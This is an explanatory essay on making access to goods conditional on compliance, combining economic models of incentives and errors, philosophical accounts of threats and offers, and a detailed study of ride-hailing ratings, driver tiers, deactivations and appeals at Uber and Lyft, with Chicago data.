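# AI systems that make access to goods conditional on compliance

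## How conditional access changes behaviour

Conditionality means making a benefit or service depend on the recipient's behaviour. For example, a welfare office may stop the payments of people who miss appointments, and a ride-hailing company may close the accounts of drivers whose ratings fall too low. The idea is much older than computers. Under England's Poor Law of 1834, poor people got relief by living in a workhouse. Software now makes, or advises on, many decisions about who gets what. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) gives housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations as examples of scarce goods that AI helps institutions to distribute.

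The allocator is the person, organisation or software that decides who receives a good and how much. It sets a condition, which is something a person must do, or must appear in the records as having done, to get or keep the good. Allocators seldom see the behaviour, so they rely on a record that stands in for it, such as a star rating, an attendance log or a payslip due by a deadline. If the record shows that someone has not met the condition, the allocator can impose a sanction by reducing, suspending or permanently ending access. An appeal is the person's chance to have someone review the record or the decision.

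A system's record of people's behaviour can differ from what they actually do. Homelessness services often rank households by a vulnerability score, a stand-in for how badly each would do without help, and Das mentions reports from Los Angeles of people giving false answers to get a more favourable score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe the general problem. An evaluator sees only features, such as test scores, that depend on hidden effort. Some of that effort, called gaming, raises the features without changing what the evaluator cares about.

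### Selecting people and changing them

An allocator can use a condition to find the right recipients or to change what recipients do. *Workfare versus Welfare* (Besley and Coate, 1992) distinguishes these two purposes for work requirements. The purpose of a condition affects what counts as success.

Conditions can affect who claims a benefit, which is called screening. In one model, a government wants to bring everyone up to a minimum income but cannot observe who is able to earn more. If it offers cash to anyone who claims to be poor, better-paid people will claim too. Requiring work in exchange discourages people who could earn more elsewhere, and this is the requirement's only purpose, since the work produces nothing. But poor people also lose hours they would have spent in paid work, so the government has to pay them more to reach the same minimum. If the government can already observe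 earning ability, and nobody can change theirs, the cheapest programme has no work requirement.

The deterrent argument holds that if relief is unpleasant enough, people will acquire skills earlier in life that keep them from needing it. The Poor Law commissioners reasoned this way when they wanted the pauper's condition to be worse than that of the poorest independent labourer.

Screening is meant to make some people leave, and those who stay need not change their behaviour. An allocator that wants to change recipients' behaviour learns much less from a departure, which may mean that the person no longer needs the good or that the condition was too much trouble. One assessment can both screen people and change their behaviour, as Kleinberg and Raghavan note of exams and job evaluations, so a fall in the number of recipients is hard to interpret without knowing who left and what happened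 to them.

### The compliance rule

Suppose complying costs a person *C*, in money, time or effort, and losing access would cost *L*. Someone who ignores the condition loses access with probability *q*. Someone who complies can still lose access, through a faulty record or a lost form, with probability *w*. Ignoring the condition then costs *q* × *L* on average, and complying costs *C* + *w* × *L*. Complying is the cheaper course when

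*C* < (*q* − *w*) × *L*.

The right-hand side measures the threat's strength as an incentive. It depends on the gap between the two chances, so sanctioning many people creates little incentive to comply if compliers and non-compliers are sanctioned at similar rates. The loss *L* is the value of access minus the value of the outside option, which is the person's best alternative if access ends.

In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the same rule for fines. A person breaks the law when the gain exceeds the expected fine if they break it minus the expected fine if they don't. Acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both shrink that difference. Polinsky and Shavell credit this result to the economist Ivan Png.

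Suppose a person loses 40 by complying with a condition and 500 if their access is cut off. The chance of cut-off is 20% if they ignore the condition and 5% if they meet it. Complying reduces their expected loss from cut-off by 15% of 500, or 75, which is more than the 40 they lose by complying, so they comply. The other rows change one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Situation | Chance if not complying | Chance if complying | Loss | Worth of the threat | Complies at a cost of 40? |
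|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 5% | 500 | 75 | Yes |
| More mistakes | 20% | 15% | 500 | 25 | No |
| Better outside option | 20% | 5% | 200 | 30 | No |
| More mistakes, harsher sanction | 20% | 15% | 900 | 45 | Yes |

With more mistakes, three times as many compliers lose access, and complying is no longer worthwhile. This happens once a complier's chance of losing access reaches 12%. An allocator could restore the incentive by making the sanction more severe, as in the last row, but the average complier's expected loss from wrongful cut-offs would then be 135, compared with 25 at the start. Better records would achieve the same compliance with far less harm to the people who comply.

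With a better outside option, the loss falls to 200, and this person would be indifferent between complying and refusing even if the allocator never sanctioned anyone who complied. The better option also reduces the harm to anyone who loses access by mistake. Anything that makes people less dependent on the allocator protects them from its errors and reduces its influence over them, and I see no way to design a scheme that has only one of these effects.

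Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the effect of wrongly applied fines in a laboratory in Milan. Each student had 10 euros and could take 10 more from another participant, at the risk of a 10-euro fine. When every thief was fined and nobody else was, 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief was fined but so were half of the honest participants, 87% stole. In a second study, with 144 students who each decided once, 75% stole when thieves could escape the fine and 92% stole when honest participants could be fined. Both errors made stealing equally attractive in money terms, so students who weighed only the expected money would have stolen equally often under either. The explanation seems to be risk aversion. An honest participant who was wrongly fined ended up with nothing, and the gap disappeared once the experimenters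 adjusted the starting sums to allow for this. Students playing for 10 euros are in a very different position from people who depend on a benefit for rent. Still, if the explanation is right, wrongful cut-offs should reduce compliance more among people with little to fall back on.

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models how the threat of dismissal depends on a worker's outside option. Workers either make a fixed effort or shirk, and employers fire shirkers but catch them only some of the time. A worker makes the effort only if the detection rate multiplied by the difference in value between having the job and being unemployed is at least the cost of the effort. If a fired worker could immediately get an identical job, that difference would be zero and everyone would shirk. Firms therefore raise wages to make dismissal a greater loss. When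 all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a penalty. More generous unemployment benefits make dismissal less painful, so firms must pay more to get the same effort.

In this model, no one who works is fired for shirking, so *w* is zero. Workers do lose jobs for unrelated reasons, at the same rate whether they shirk or not. This equal risk cancels out of the one-off compliance rule, but over a longer period it weakens the incentive to work, because someone who expects to lose the job anyway has less to lose by shirking.

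Shapiro and Stiglitz also consider having workers post a bond that they forfeit if caught shirking. But the firm would profit from a false accusation, and outsiders can rarely observe effort well enough to contradict it. The firm's concern for its reputation only partly solves this, because job applicants cannot tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. Any allocator that saves money each time it ends someone's access has the same incentive to make false accusations, which is a good reason to have someone else decide appeals.

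Some field evidence supports the outside-option effect. Lusher, Schnorr and Taylor (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance as a Worker Indiscipline Device?*, compared changes in American unemployment benefits during the Great Recession with the scanning speed of individual supermarket cashiers. More generous benefits were associated with a modest but statistically significant reduction in productivity, and this association was strongest among experienced and less productive cashiers.

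The compliance rule leaves out how people interpret a penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a study of daycare centres by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which a fine for late pickups led to more of them. Parents saw the fine as the price of permission to be late. A small penalty can therefore lead to less compliance than no penalty if it replaces a sense of obligation with a charge that people are happy to pay.

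### Four results, and a person who cannot comply

A condition can lead to real change, in which people do what the allocator wanted, or to gaming, in which only the record improves. Some people exit, by leaving or never applying. Others are wrongfully cut off, even though they met the condition or should have been exempt. A wrongful cut-off often starts as a procedural loss, in which access ends because a form or proof is missing, whether or not the person met the condition.

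Gaming a test usually takes less effort than real improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models why people might still choose to improve when they face the same kind of test repeatedly. Real improvement partly carries over to the next round, while a faked score has to be faked again. If a person keeps 90% of a skill from one round to the next, and gives the next round 90% of the weight of the present one, the effective effort of improving falls to 19% of the initial effort. People will still game the test if that takes less effort than this, whatever the allocator does with the threshold.

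The height of the threshold also matters. In the version with a single test and a moderate threshold, people just below it improve, those further below cheat, and those furthest below do nothing. When the threshold is very high, nobody below it improves. These are mathematical results about rational agents, but they suggest that the same threshold can affect people differently depending on where they start.

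Kleinberg and Raghavan study how the choice of measurements affects gaming. If people can score better by moving effort from the actions an evaluator wants to actions it does not want, no scoring rule based on those measurements will produce the wanted behaviour. If they cannot, a weighted sum of the measurements is enough. For example, a restaurant can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food improves both reviews and visitor numbers. A review site that counts both gives the owner more reason to put effort into the food.

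Under the compliance rule as written, no one has a reason to leave, because a person can always stay, ignore the condition and hope to avoid a sanction. To explain exit, the rule must also include the burdens of staying, such as appointments, forms or intrusive questions. Leaving makes sense when these outweigh the value of access, after allowing for the risk of a sanction. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that mistaken legal penalties discourage people from taking part in useful activities at all. Measurement alone can have this effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a child-welfare risk score that included a family's past use of food stamps and public housing. This could lead parents to avoid both for fear of looking dangerous.

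Some people cannot comply at all, perhaps because they are ill or because the only way to report is a website they cannot use. For them, *C* is effectively infinite, so no threat will change their behaviour and a harsher sanction only increases the harm. Their loss of access is a wrongful cut-off if the scheme's rules exempt them. Otherwise, the allocator has applied its rules correctly but still achieved nothing. In the record, these people may look exactly like those who refused.

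### When a conditional offer is a threat

The compliance rule works the same way whether the allocator promises a good or threatens to remove it, but people judge the two very differently. The modern philosophical debate about how to distinguish threats from offers began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they share a logical form, in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. The distinction depends on whether the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A robber's victim who refuses to pay ends up worse off than normal, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who declines a holiday package is no worse off than before, so the salesman has made an offer.

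The "normal" baseline can mean what a person would expect to happen or what others owe them. In Nozick's best-known example, quoted in Kiener's *Coercion*, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat compared with what anyone owes the slave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat.

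What a person expects sometimes matters more than what morality requires in deciding whether a condition is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. We may suppose that the supplier morally should provide no drug at all. Nozick still calls the demand a threat, because it worsens the deal the addict had come to rely on.

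Suppose a state has paid a benefit without conditions for years and then adds a work requirement. Measured against what existing recipients expected, this is a threat. Someone who first applies ten years later already expects the requirement, so for them the same rule is an offer. If expectation were the only test, an allocator could turn its threats into offers by keeping them in place long enough. Measuring the requirement against what people are owed avoids that result, but classifying the scheme then requires first settling what the state owes its citizens, which is often what the political argument is about.

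Many real schemes combine a reward with a penalty. *Coercive Offers* explains the philosopher Hillel Steiner's term for these, "throffers". Compared with no proposal, a throffer leaves a person better off if they comply and worse off if they refuse. For example, a programme might pay a training bonus to people who attend and cut the basic payment of people who do not. On the baseline test, this counts as a threat because refusing leaves the person worse off than when they started.

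A threat in this sense need not be coercive or wrong. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book that is a standard reference, held that a proposal coerces only if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener reports that on moralised views like this, an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not coercing anyone. Critics reply that a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot is plainly coercing them, and legitimately.

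David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, rejects the moral test and argues that coercion is wrong because of the loss of freedom. He thinks even an offer can coerce if the party making it has blocked the recipient's way to something better. His example is an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. Joan McGregor, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drops the baseline altogether. She asks whether the weaker party has an alternative, whether the stronger party controls some serious harm to them, such as the loss of health or security, and whether it takes advantage of that position. On her account, the poor outside option that makes a sanction effective in the compliance rule also helps make it coercive.

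## Star ratings and job priority in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies let people start driving after a short online check and rely on passengers to rate their work. In Chicago in 2017, a new taxi driver had to take a two-week course and pass an exam. A new driver on UberX, Uber's standard service, needed only a licence, an insured car and an acceptable record. Passengers' ratings then helped decide whether the driver could stay. Ratings also affect who gets the better jobs, as does how often each driver accepts the jobs offered.

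### From stars to a closed account

After a trip, the passenger can rate the driver from one to five stars. According to Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025), the company averages an American driver's last 500 ratings and sets a minimum average for each city. It warns drivers who approach the minimum. Those who fall below it risk deactivation, meaning Uber suspends or closes their account. Complaints and suspected fraud can also lead to deactivation through a separate process.

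Uber's slide deck *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023) describes how the company handled drivers with low ratings. The minimum average rating in Minneapolis and St Paul was 4.5, which Uber said was the lowest minimum in the country. Uber suspended drivers who fell below it until they completed a quality improvement course. They then had several trips to raise their average. If it stayed too low, Uber permanently closed their accounts.

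If a passenger gives one star instead of five, the average of a driver with 500 ratings falls by only 0.008, while that of a driver with 25 ratings falls by 0.16. Uber removes some ratings that it considers unfair, such as those from riders who consistently give low marks and those with comments about prices, traffic or faulty directions. A passenger who leaves three stars over the price but doesn't give the reason still lowers the driver's average.

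### Who gets the better jobs

Uber also sorts drivers into four tiers, called Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond. Under its terms for most American cities, last changed in August (Uber, 2026), drivers earn a point for each trip, and their points reset to zero every three months. To rise above Blue, drivers need enough points and may also have to meet targets for their star rating, cancellation rate, acceptance rate and a driving score based on phone sensors. Uber calculates the acceptance rate from the last 100 requests it sent only to that driver. Both declining a request and letting it expire lower the rate.

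In most places, Uber drivers in the Gold tier and above earn 5% more on UberX and other ordinary rides. They receive a larger share of the requests that no other driver can take, and priority when several drivers ask for the same trip. Platinum drivers are more likely to get advance bookings, and Diamond drivers go to the front of the queue at some airports. The standard for these rewards can be much higher than for staying on the app. Uber's older terms for California required 4.75 stars to keep a tier.

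According to Uber's 2023 slides, drivers are not deactivated for their acceptance or cancellation rates, so they are free to refuse badly paid trips. But a driver who would make $800 a week from eligible fares in the Blue tier makes $840 in Gold, before counting any better jobs. A driver close to the Gold cut-off may therefore accept a trip that is not worth taking by itself. Unlike a bonus, priority cannot go to everyone who qualifies, because moving one driver to the front of an airport queue makes the others wait longer.

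To earn rewards, Lyft drivers must meet requirements for rating, acceptance rate, cancellation rate and safety flags. Lyft has dropped driving scores, whereas Uber added one to its requirements for Gold and above in February (Uber, 2026). To qualify for Gold, Uber's food couriers in California must accept at least 30% of offers, deliver at least 80% of orders on time, cancel no more than 8% and satisfy at least 90% of customers (Uber, 2026).

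A ranking can discriminate against workers even when its records are correct. In Italy, the food-delivery company Deliveroo let its riders book shifts for the coming week on Mondays. Riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m., when fewer shifts were left. The statistics covered how often riders worked at the busiest times and how often they missed a booked shift or cancelled it with less than 24 hours' notice. Three trade unions sued the company in Bologna, and on 31 December 2020 the court ruled that the system was discriminatory.

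Deliveroo had lowered a rider's standing for almost any absence, whether the rider was ill, caring for a sick child, on strike or simply did not turn up. The court held that treating these absences alike put people with protected reasons at a disadvantage, and it ordered the company to pay €50,000 in damages. It noted that Deliveroo did make allowances in a few situations, such as a fault in its own app, and so could have made others. By then Deliveroo had stopped using the system. The system could harm riders even if they kept their accounts, because a late booking time was enough to make them miss the best shifts.

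### Driving quality at Uber

A rise in ratings does not prove that a driver's work has improved, so researchers need another measure of it. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) uses data from Uber's app, which recorded the location, speed and acceleration of drivers' phones every two seconds. The data cover about 7.8 million UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017. The researchers, one of whom worked for Uber at the time, measured hard braking, hard acceleration and speed relative to other Uber drivers on the same stretch of road. They also estimated whether the phone was in a mount and whether the driver was handling it.

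The researchers then compared similar trips by the same driver to see how riders' ratings changed with each driving measure. Riders preferred smooth trips at a steady, moderate speed, with the driver's hands off the phone. The researchers used these results to build a driving score, which estimates how many stars a trip's driving would add to or subtract from its rating. The scores are tiny because most passengers give five stars whatever happens, so they are easier to read in standard deviations, which measure how much the score typically varies from trip to trip.

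The team compared these trips with about 164,000 on UberTaxi, which let riders order a licensed taxi. Riders could rate taxi drivers too, but Uber had no process for removing them. In the 2019 draft, UberX trips scored 0.16 standard deviations better than similar taxi trips, but the revised paper, *Service Quality on Online Platforms* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2024), found the two groups comparable. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) reports that UberX drivers did better on speeding, braking and acceleration, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. UberX and taxi drivers also differed in how they earned money and whether they owned their cars, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ratings. It does suggest that Uber achieved about the same driving quality without taxi-style licensing.

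The warnings provide more direct evidence. In Chicago, Uber sent a first notice when a driver's averages over the last 50 and the last 500 ratings were both below 4.6, and a second when both were below 4.5. It suspended the driver when both were below 4.4. Suspended drivers could return if they passed a course, but they got a third notice if their averages were still below 4.4, and after that they faced permanent removal. Each step came at least 25 rated trips after the previous one. The researchers compared each driver's trips before and after the notices.

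They also studied an experiment in which Uber gave a random group of drivers a dashboard with details of their driving on individual trips. The other drivers still received a simpler weekly report. The table gives the main results from the 2019 draft. The last column converts them at the rate implied by the taxi comparison, where 0.0035 stars equalled 0.16 standard deviations.

| What the driver received | Change in driving score (stars) | In standard deviations |
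|---|---|---|
| First notice | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| Second notice | 0.0003 (not statistically significant) | 0.01 |
| Third notice, after suspension and a course | 0.0027 | 0.12 |
| Access to the dashboard, all drivers | 0.0002 (weak evidence) | 0.01 |
| Access to the dashboard, worst tenth of drivers | 0.0015 | 0.07 |

Uber removed drivers for low star ratings but not for poor sensor readings, so the dashboard is the closest example here of information without a threat. It mainly helped the worst tenth of drivers, whose scores had been about 0.027 stars below everyone else's. Access to the dashboard closed roughly one-twentieth of that gap, and drivers in this group who opened it improved by nearly twice as much. The effect was stronger in San Francisco, and there was no evidence of one in New York.

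Uber sent drivers notices that their ratings were low, with links to advice and a warning that they were closer to losing their accounts. Drivers responded more than four times as strongly to the third notice as to the first, as one would expect if the threat of losing their accounts mattered. However, by then these drivers had also lost work during a suspension and taken a course, and either could have changed how they drove. Savchuk reports that the improvement continued after Uber told drivers they were no longer at risk. That fits better with learning or a new habit than with the threat, although drivers just above the cutoff still had good reason to be careful.

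The threat of removal was remote for most drivers, since those with averages below 4.4 made only 1.3% of the trips. If fear of removal were the main reason for good driving, UberX drivers should have driven best relative to taxi drivers when their ratings were low. The 2019 draft has a difference in that direction, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

Removing low-rated drivers can improve the service even if nobody drives differently, because it changes who remains. According to Savchuk, the drivers whom Uber removed for low ratings drove significantly worse than average on the sensor measures. This is good evidence that the ratings reflected real differences in driving. But some safe drivers may also have lost their work, and we cannot tell from the average how many.

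### What else a rating measures

In the 2019 draft, differences between drivers accounted for only about 5% of the trip-to-trip variation in ratings, while differences between riders accounted for 30%, because some people give five stars much more readily than others. For the driving score, differences between drivers accounted for 36% of the variation and differences between riders for 3%.

A single rating is therefore a poor guide to a driver, but an average can be much better. If the other influences on each trip are independent of one another, the driver's 5% share per trip implies that real differences between drivers make up about 96% of the variation in averages of 500 ratings. After 25 ratings, when Uber could first send a notice, the figure is only about 54%, so new drivers are much more exposed to bad luck. Under the compliance rule, luck narrows the gap between good and bad drivers'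 chances of a sanction.

Collecting more ratings does not correct a prejudice that many passengers share. If riders regularly mark a driver down for their race or accent, the lower average looks like a real difference between drivers. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality*, studied about 70,000 ratings on a platform for home repairs and similar services. Under a five-star system, non-white workers received lower ratings than white workers and earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned for the same work. These gaps disappeared when the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down. The workers had not changed, so much of the earlier difference must have come from how customers used the scale. Ride-hailing is a different market, but its passengers also rate drivers out of five stars. Uber does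 filter out riders who consistently give low ratings, but this would miss a rider who is generous to most drivers and harsh only to some.

Ratings also tend to drift upwards. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) attribute this to pressure on raters not to harm the person they are rating. Once customers know that a four-star rating can lead to someone losing work, they give five stars for an ordinary job, and the average no longer separates good workers from adequate ones. Companies can also push ratings up. Fortune (2018) reported that Lyft would count every unrated trip as five stars, on the grounds that passengers often skip the rating when nothing has gone wrong. In Chicago, passengers rated only about 30% of UberX trips, so under a similar rule most ratings could be assumed rather than given by passengers. Inflation also narrows the range of ratings in use, leaving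 a gap of only 0.2 stars in Chicago between a first warning and a suspension.

Passengers sometimes give a driver a lower rating for a delay that another driver caused. *How do Platform Participants respond to an Unfair Rating?* (Kapoor and Tucker, 2017) studied more than 500,000 trips by 2,197 drivers in Chandigarh, India. In about 3% of cases, a driver cancelled and the platform sent a replacement, whom passengers were less likely to give five stars. The app showed drivers each rating before their next trip, and those who had just missed out on five stars for this reason were also less likely to get them from the next passenger. The effect was stronger among young drivers and when the next trip came soon afterwards. Repeated unfair ratings also led some drivers to quit the platform.

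Kapoor and Tucker infer that unfair ratings upset drivers, who then do worse work. Another possible explanation is that a driver sent to rescue a delayed trip starts the next one late or in the wrong part of town, and the next passenger marks them down for it. The study also treats a missing rating as a bad one, since dissatisfied customers often leave none. At Uber, by contrast, drivers got slightly better ratings after a low one, and their driving hardly changed. Uber showed drivers a slow-moving average, whereas drivers in Chandigarh saw a rating after every trip, which may be why a single unfair rating did more harm there.

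### Working for a score

Much of the work drivers do for stars is unrelated to driving. In *Standing Out from the Crowd*, Noopur Raval and Paul Dourish (2016) use the idea of emotional labour, or managing one's own feelings to produce a feeling in someone else, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild developed in a study of flight attendants. Ride-hailing drivers likewise have to stay cheerful late in a shift, put up with rudeness and judge whether a passenger wants to talk. Raval and Dourish also describe the work drivers put into their appearance and the time they spend waiting between fares. Drivers are paid only for the trip, but they may lose stars if they neglect this other work.

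Uber's *Understand and improve your driver rating* recommends that drivers be polite in conversation, dress neatly, open doors when possible and offer extras such as water, snacks or phone chargers. Handing out water makes drivers stand out only while few of them do it, because once all of them do, passengers come to expect it and every driver pays for the bottles just to keep the same rating.

Drivers know that passengers give the stars, but they know much less about how the app uses them. *QuaLLM* (2024), which used a language model to analyse drivers' posts in online forums, reports that drivers' concerns included uncertainty about how ratings work and how they affect job opportunities. Some drivers believed that the app favoured newcomers, and a belief like this can change what drivers do even if it is false.

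Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) follows freelancers on a hiring platform for more than three years and examines how they responded to a score with secret criteria. The platform introduced the score because ratings had become too similar to distinguish one freelancer from another. Freelancers knew that the score affected their chances of being hired, but they could not work out how to raise it. Some experimented, while others used the platform less to avoid lowering their score, depending on how successful they were, how much they needed the work and whether their score had already fallen.

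Keeping criteria secret is a common defence against gaming, because people cannot easily fake a measure they do not understand. But secrecy also kept Rahman's freelancers from deliberately complying, and they put some of their effort into guessing. Those who withdrew were not necessarily bad at the job, and the platform lost some of their work because they could not tell which jobs were safe to take.

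In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, a seven-year study of ride-hailing, Lindsey Cameron (2024) found that some drivers mostly followed the app's prompts, while others manipulated the information they gave it. Both tactics left drivers feeling skilful and in control, and kept them working in ways that suited the company. A company could easily mistake the enthusiasm Cameron describes for agreement with its rules. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarises other research in which Uber drivers rejected selected rides and tried to trigger higher prices, and platform workers asked customers for good ratings.

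### Better driving and better manners

Warnings led to a small improvement in driving, according to the sensor data. In the 2019 draft, drivers who had received a notice kept their phones in a mount more often and handled them less, each by around 0.05 standard deviations. Hard braking showed no clear change. Ratings rose by about 0.11 stars after a notice, but the driving score rose by only 0.0006 stars, so better driving accounts for almost none of the increase in ratings.

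Some of the difference is probably luck, because Uber sends a notice after a run of poor ratings, and such runs tend to end even if the driver changes nothing. The rest must come from things the driving score doesn't measure. Athey and colleagues suggest that drivers may have become friendlier or started cleaning their cars.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the rating. If the purpose is to please passengers, a clean car and a pleasant conversation are real improvements, even when the driver is only acting friendly. But if passengers or regulators treat the rating as evidence of safety, it can mislead them, because a driver can raise it with snacks and small talk without changing how they drive. Similarly, a driver who accepts more trips to keep Gold status has done what Uber wanted, but this does not make any of those trips safer.

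Star ratings also do little to control driver behavior that passengers cannot see. A passenger who does not know the city may give five stars for a pleasant ride that took too long. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi) compared the routes of taxi and Uber drivers with the best available route. Taxi drivers detoured by about 7% on airport trips, and by more when the passenger was not local. Uber drivers were more likely to detour on airport routes when surge pricing, which raises fares at busy times, was high.

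Uber's sensor score could make up for some of this by rewarding the driving itself. Drivers had little reason to deceive the sensors in 2017, which makes the Chicago results more trustworthy. The score can now affect who gets an extra 5% on each fare, so drivers have more reason to brake gently and keep their hands off the phone, but also to look for ways to cheat.

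## How gig workers lose their accounts

A driver with high ratings can still lose an account. Gregory Hardin, a Chicago driver who says his ratings were high, had worked for Uber for about two years when he bought a new iPhone in 2026. According to *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026), Uber flagged his account because he had signed in on a second device, and he lost access two weeks after buying the phone. He wrote a long appeal and emailed the company repeatedly, but Uber did not change its decision.

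In its 2023 slides, Uber listed account sharing and having several devices online at once under one account as signs of fraud. An honest driver could trigger the multiple-device flag by setting up a new phone before logging out of the old one, which may be what happened to Hardin.

### From a flag to a closed account

*Deactivations Presentation to the Minnesota TNC Task Force* (Kent, 2023) describes how Lyft deactivates drivers. A user's report or the app flags an account. Lyft may block the driver while an agent investigates, and it then either restores access or closes the account and emails the driver. Some problems, such as an expired document, need no investigation because the driver can fix them in the app.

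Uber's process is similar, but varies with what triggers it. If a passenger complains, support staff read the report, and Uber may put the account on hold while they look into it. For identity checks, the driver takes a photo that must match their profile photo, and bad lighting or a changed appearance can make the check fail. Uber uses software and specialist staff to look for fraud.

Background checks cover criminal and driving records, and a pending charge can be enough to fail. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* classes a failed check as a loss of eligibility, "not a deactivation", so in most places the driver cannot use the appeal process in the app. A company's count of deactivations may therefore leave out many people who can no longer work. Capital & Main's *Striking Back* reports that Uber removed 80,000 drivers because of annual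 background checks, a figure from the company's safety report for 2019 and 2020.

Software does much of the flagging, but Uber says people make the final decisions. In 2023, it said that human reviewers took part in the "vast majority" of decisions about access. By June 2026, it said that no driver lost an account without a human review, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Uber's published policies leave out exactly which rules trigger a fraud flag, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject a flag. The rejection rate matters most because, if reviewers approve nearly every flag, the software is in effect making the decision.

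Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a Chicago-area driver who sent Uber a temporary licence downloaded from the state's website. Uber rejected it as fraudulent and then turned down her appeal. Support staff told her that an AI system had flagged the licence, while Uber told the reporters that a human reviewer had got it wrong, and these accounts could both be true. Within days of the reporters' inquiry, Uber restored her account and paid her estimated earnings for the three months she had lost.

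Other drivers then contacted the television station, ABC7 Chicago. One had a new licence that left out his middle initial because it was not on his birth certificate. Another had updated her licence to show her married name. Uber had wrongly removed both for fraud, and it reinstated them only after the station passed on their documents.

Kent argues that needless removals are against Lyft's interests, because the company spends heavily on recruiting drivers and needs enough of them on the road. This is fair, but losing one driver costs a large company little, while keeping a dangerous one could cost it a great deal. A company can therefore save money even if it wrongly removes many drivers for each dangerous one it catches. Risking a wrongful removal is much easier to defend after a report of sexual assault than over a missing middle initial. Uber has openly accepted some of that risk for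 sexual assault reports, where it requires neither corroboration nor certainty because there is often no other evidence.

### Company appeals and the 2026 changes

Uber drivers appeal through a Review Center in the app, where they can read the reason for the decision and upload recordings or documents. In 2023, Uber said it reversed a decision if the driver supplied new and relevant information, if the company had made an error, or if the passenger seemed to be complaining to get a refund. In Colorado, drivers have 30 days to appeal, and Uber normally has to answer within 14. At Lyft, a second member of the safety team reviews the evidence. Lyft typically allows one formal appeal per removal, according to *Uber's NEW Deactivation Policies* (Avedian, 2026), a newsletter for drivers.

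It is hard for workers to win an appeal that depends on new evidence if they don't know the evidence against them. A driver accused of dangerous driving on a particular trip can send dashcam footage, but it is less obvious what Hardin could have sent to prove that both phones were his and that nobody else had used them.

On 17 April 2026, Uber announced changes in *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026). Drivers can now see some reports about their behaviour in the app and respond before Uber decides whether to remove the driver. The announcement also covered free drug tests for drivers accused of impairment, and partial removals, such as stopping a courier from delivering alcohol but not food. Both were already in Uber's Colorado policy in February. In June, after the cases in Chicago, Uber said it was also adding a way for drivers to request additional reviews. Lyft had added an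 appeal button to its app in early 2024.

Advance notice of passengers' reports should help drivers who face false complaints. It probably would not have helped Hardin, because no passenger had reported him. Fraud cases like his are a growing share of removals in Chicago. Knowles and Green found that false information or documents accounted for just under 20% of removals in the city's records in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026.

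### What Chicago's figures count

Chicago has unusually detailed records of removals. According to city data in Walk-Morris's article, ride-hailing companies removed more than 30,000 drivers there between 1 January 2019 and 20 July 2026, and about 3.5% of those drivers regained access. The data do not show which company removed each driver.

NBC Chicago's *'Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* reports that ride-hailing drivers in Chicago need a city licence, which the city suspends when any one company deactivates them. From 2019 to 2024, 20,659 drivers lost their licences this way, and 3.7% had them reinstated. The annual number rose by 1,300% over the period, but an organiser of drivers said the companies had only begun sharing this information about six years earlier, so some of the rise may reflect better reporting.

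Because of the licence rule, a driver removed by Uber cannot simply switch to Lyft. Ceresa Cohran, who had a 4.92-star rating, lost her Uber account in April 2024 after a passenger accused her of spitting, which she denied. She started driving for Lyft, which removed her two weeks later and told her it had no information about the incident. Her car was repossessed. She sued, reached a settlement, and can drive for Uber again. In terms of the compliance rule, Chicago increases the loss from a sanction by removing the driver's best outside option. Yet the City of Chicago's *Information for Ride-Hail Drivers* (2024) states that the city has no legal authority over the companies' deactivation processes.

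A reinstatement rate of 3.5% does not show how many removals were wrong. Suppose companies remove 1,000 drivers and later reinstate 35. They may have made 35 mistakes and corrected all of them. Or they may have made 350 mistakes, with half of the affected drivers appealing and one in five appeals succeeding, which would also result in 35 reinstatements.

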